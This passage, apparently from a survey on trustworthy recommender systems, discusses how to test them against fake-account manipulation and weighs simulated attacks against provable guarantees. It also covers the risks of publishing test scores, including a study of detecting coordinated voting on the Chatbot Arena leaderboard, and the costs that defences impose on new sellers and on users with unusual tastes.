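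Most tests still attack a system once and measure the result. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, criticizes this focus on a one-time loss of performance and calls for tests of how stable a system's reasoning, searches and conversations are. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulate how coordinated accounts, the ranking and ordinary users keep responding to one another after the initial attack. This could show whether real users spread a planted item further or correct it, though that depends on how realistically the simulated users behave.

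These frameworks measure how well an attack works but not whether it is profitable. To calculate the profit, a designer also needs the price of accounts, the follow rate and the seller's margin.

### Unknown attacks and published scores

A test can include only attacks that somebody has thought of. Item-based filtering looked safe until researchers aimed fake profiles at people with particular tastes. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which new defences stop existing attacks and researchers then design new attacks that get past those defences. It proposes provably robust recommenders instead.

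A simulated attack gives a lower bound on what a manipulator could achieve, so a high attack profit is a clear warning, but a low one does not prove that a system is safe. A mathematical guarantee gives an upper bound that covers even methods nobody has tried, but existing guarantees often apply to average or net damage rather than the exposure of a single product. Designers can use both and treat the gap between the two bounds as their remaining uncertainty about how much a manipulator could achieve.

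If a shop published System B's break-even cost of $16, sellers would learn that the system was worth attacking. Engineers might also tune the system to resist only the published test. A shop can reduce this risk by keeping some test attacks secret, replacing them regularly and paying outsiders to find new ones.

Even an ordinary public ranking can help manipulators avoid detection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Its statistical test could identify accounts that voted at random whenever their favoured chatbot did not appear, but accounts that voted for the higher-ranked chatbot in those cases easily avoided detection. Publishing a slightly altered ranking would expose these accounts, but larger alterations make the ranking less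 useful to everyone else.

### Costs to new sellers and unusual users

A defence that limits the influence of unfamiliar data will also hold back honest newcomers. If a product needs 50 ratings before it can appear on many lists, a new seller with an excellent product must wait while an established rival keeps its place. The defence can also hurt people with unusual tastes. Their recommendations depend on the few accounts with similar ratings, and a filter may flag such a small group as a coordinated attack.

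Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people on a large platform. The Chatbot Arena test flagged an account if there was less than a 1 percent chance that an honest voter would look so unusual. That threshold would flag about 10,000 out of a million honest users. Selvam and colleagues describe similar drawbacks on Community Notes, where stricter identity checks would exclude some legitimate contributors and a higher threshold for publishing would delay good notes.

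Deleting data to protect privacy may make manipulation easier. Lam and Riedl, in *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems*, warn that if a platform keeps as little data as possible, every item might have few enough ratings to be an easy target. They add, however, that attackers would then need to know which ratings the platform keeps, which could make attacks harder.

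To measure these harms, designers can report recall separately for users with common and uncommon tastes, and record how long good new products take to reach their first 1,000 viewers. If a defence lowers B's exposure gain to 1 point but doubles that wait, the shop may prefer to raise the price of fake accounts instead. Some guarantees explicitly protect minorities. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a method for deciding whom to deal with that limits the damage from each malicious user. Its guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once, even when their tastes are incompatible.
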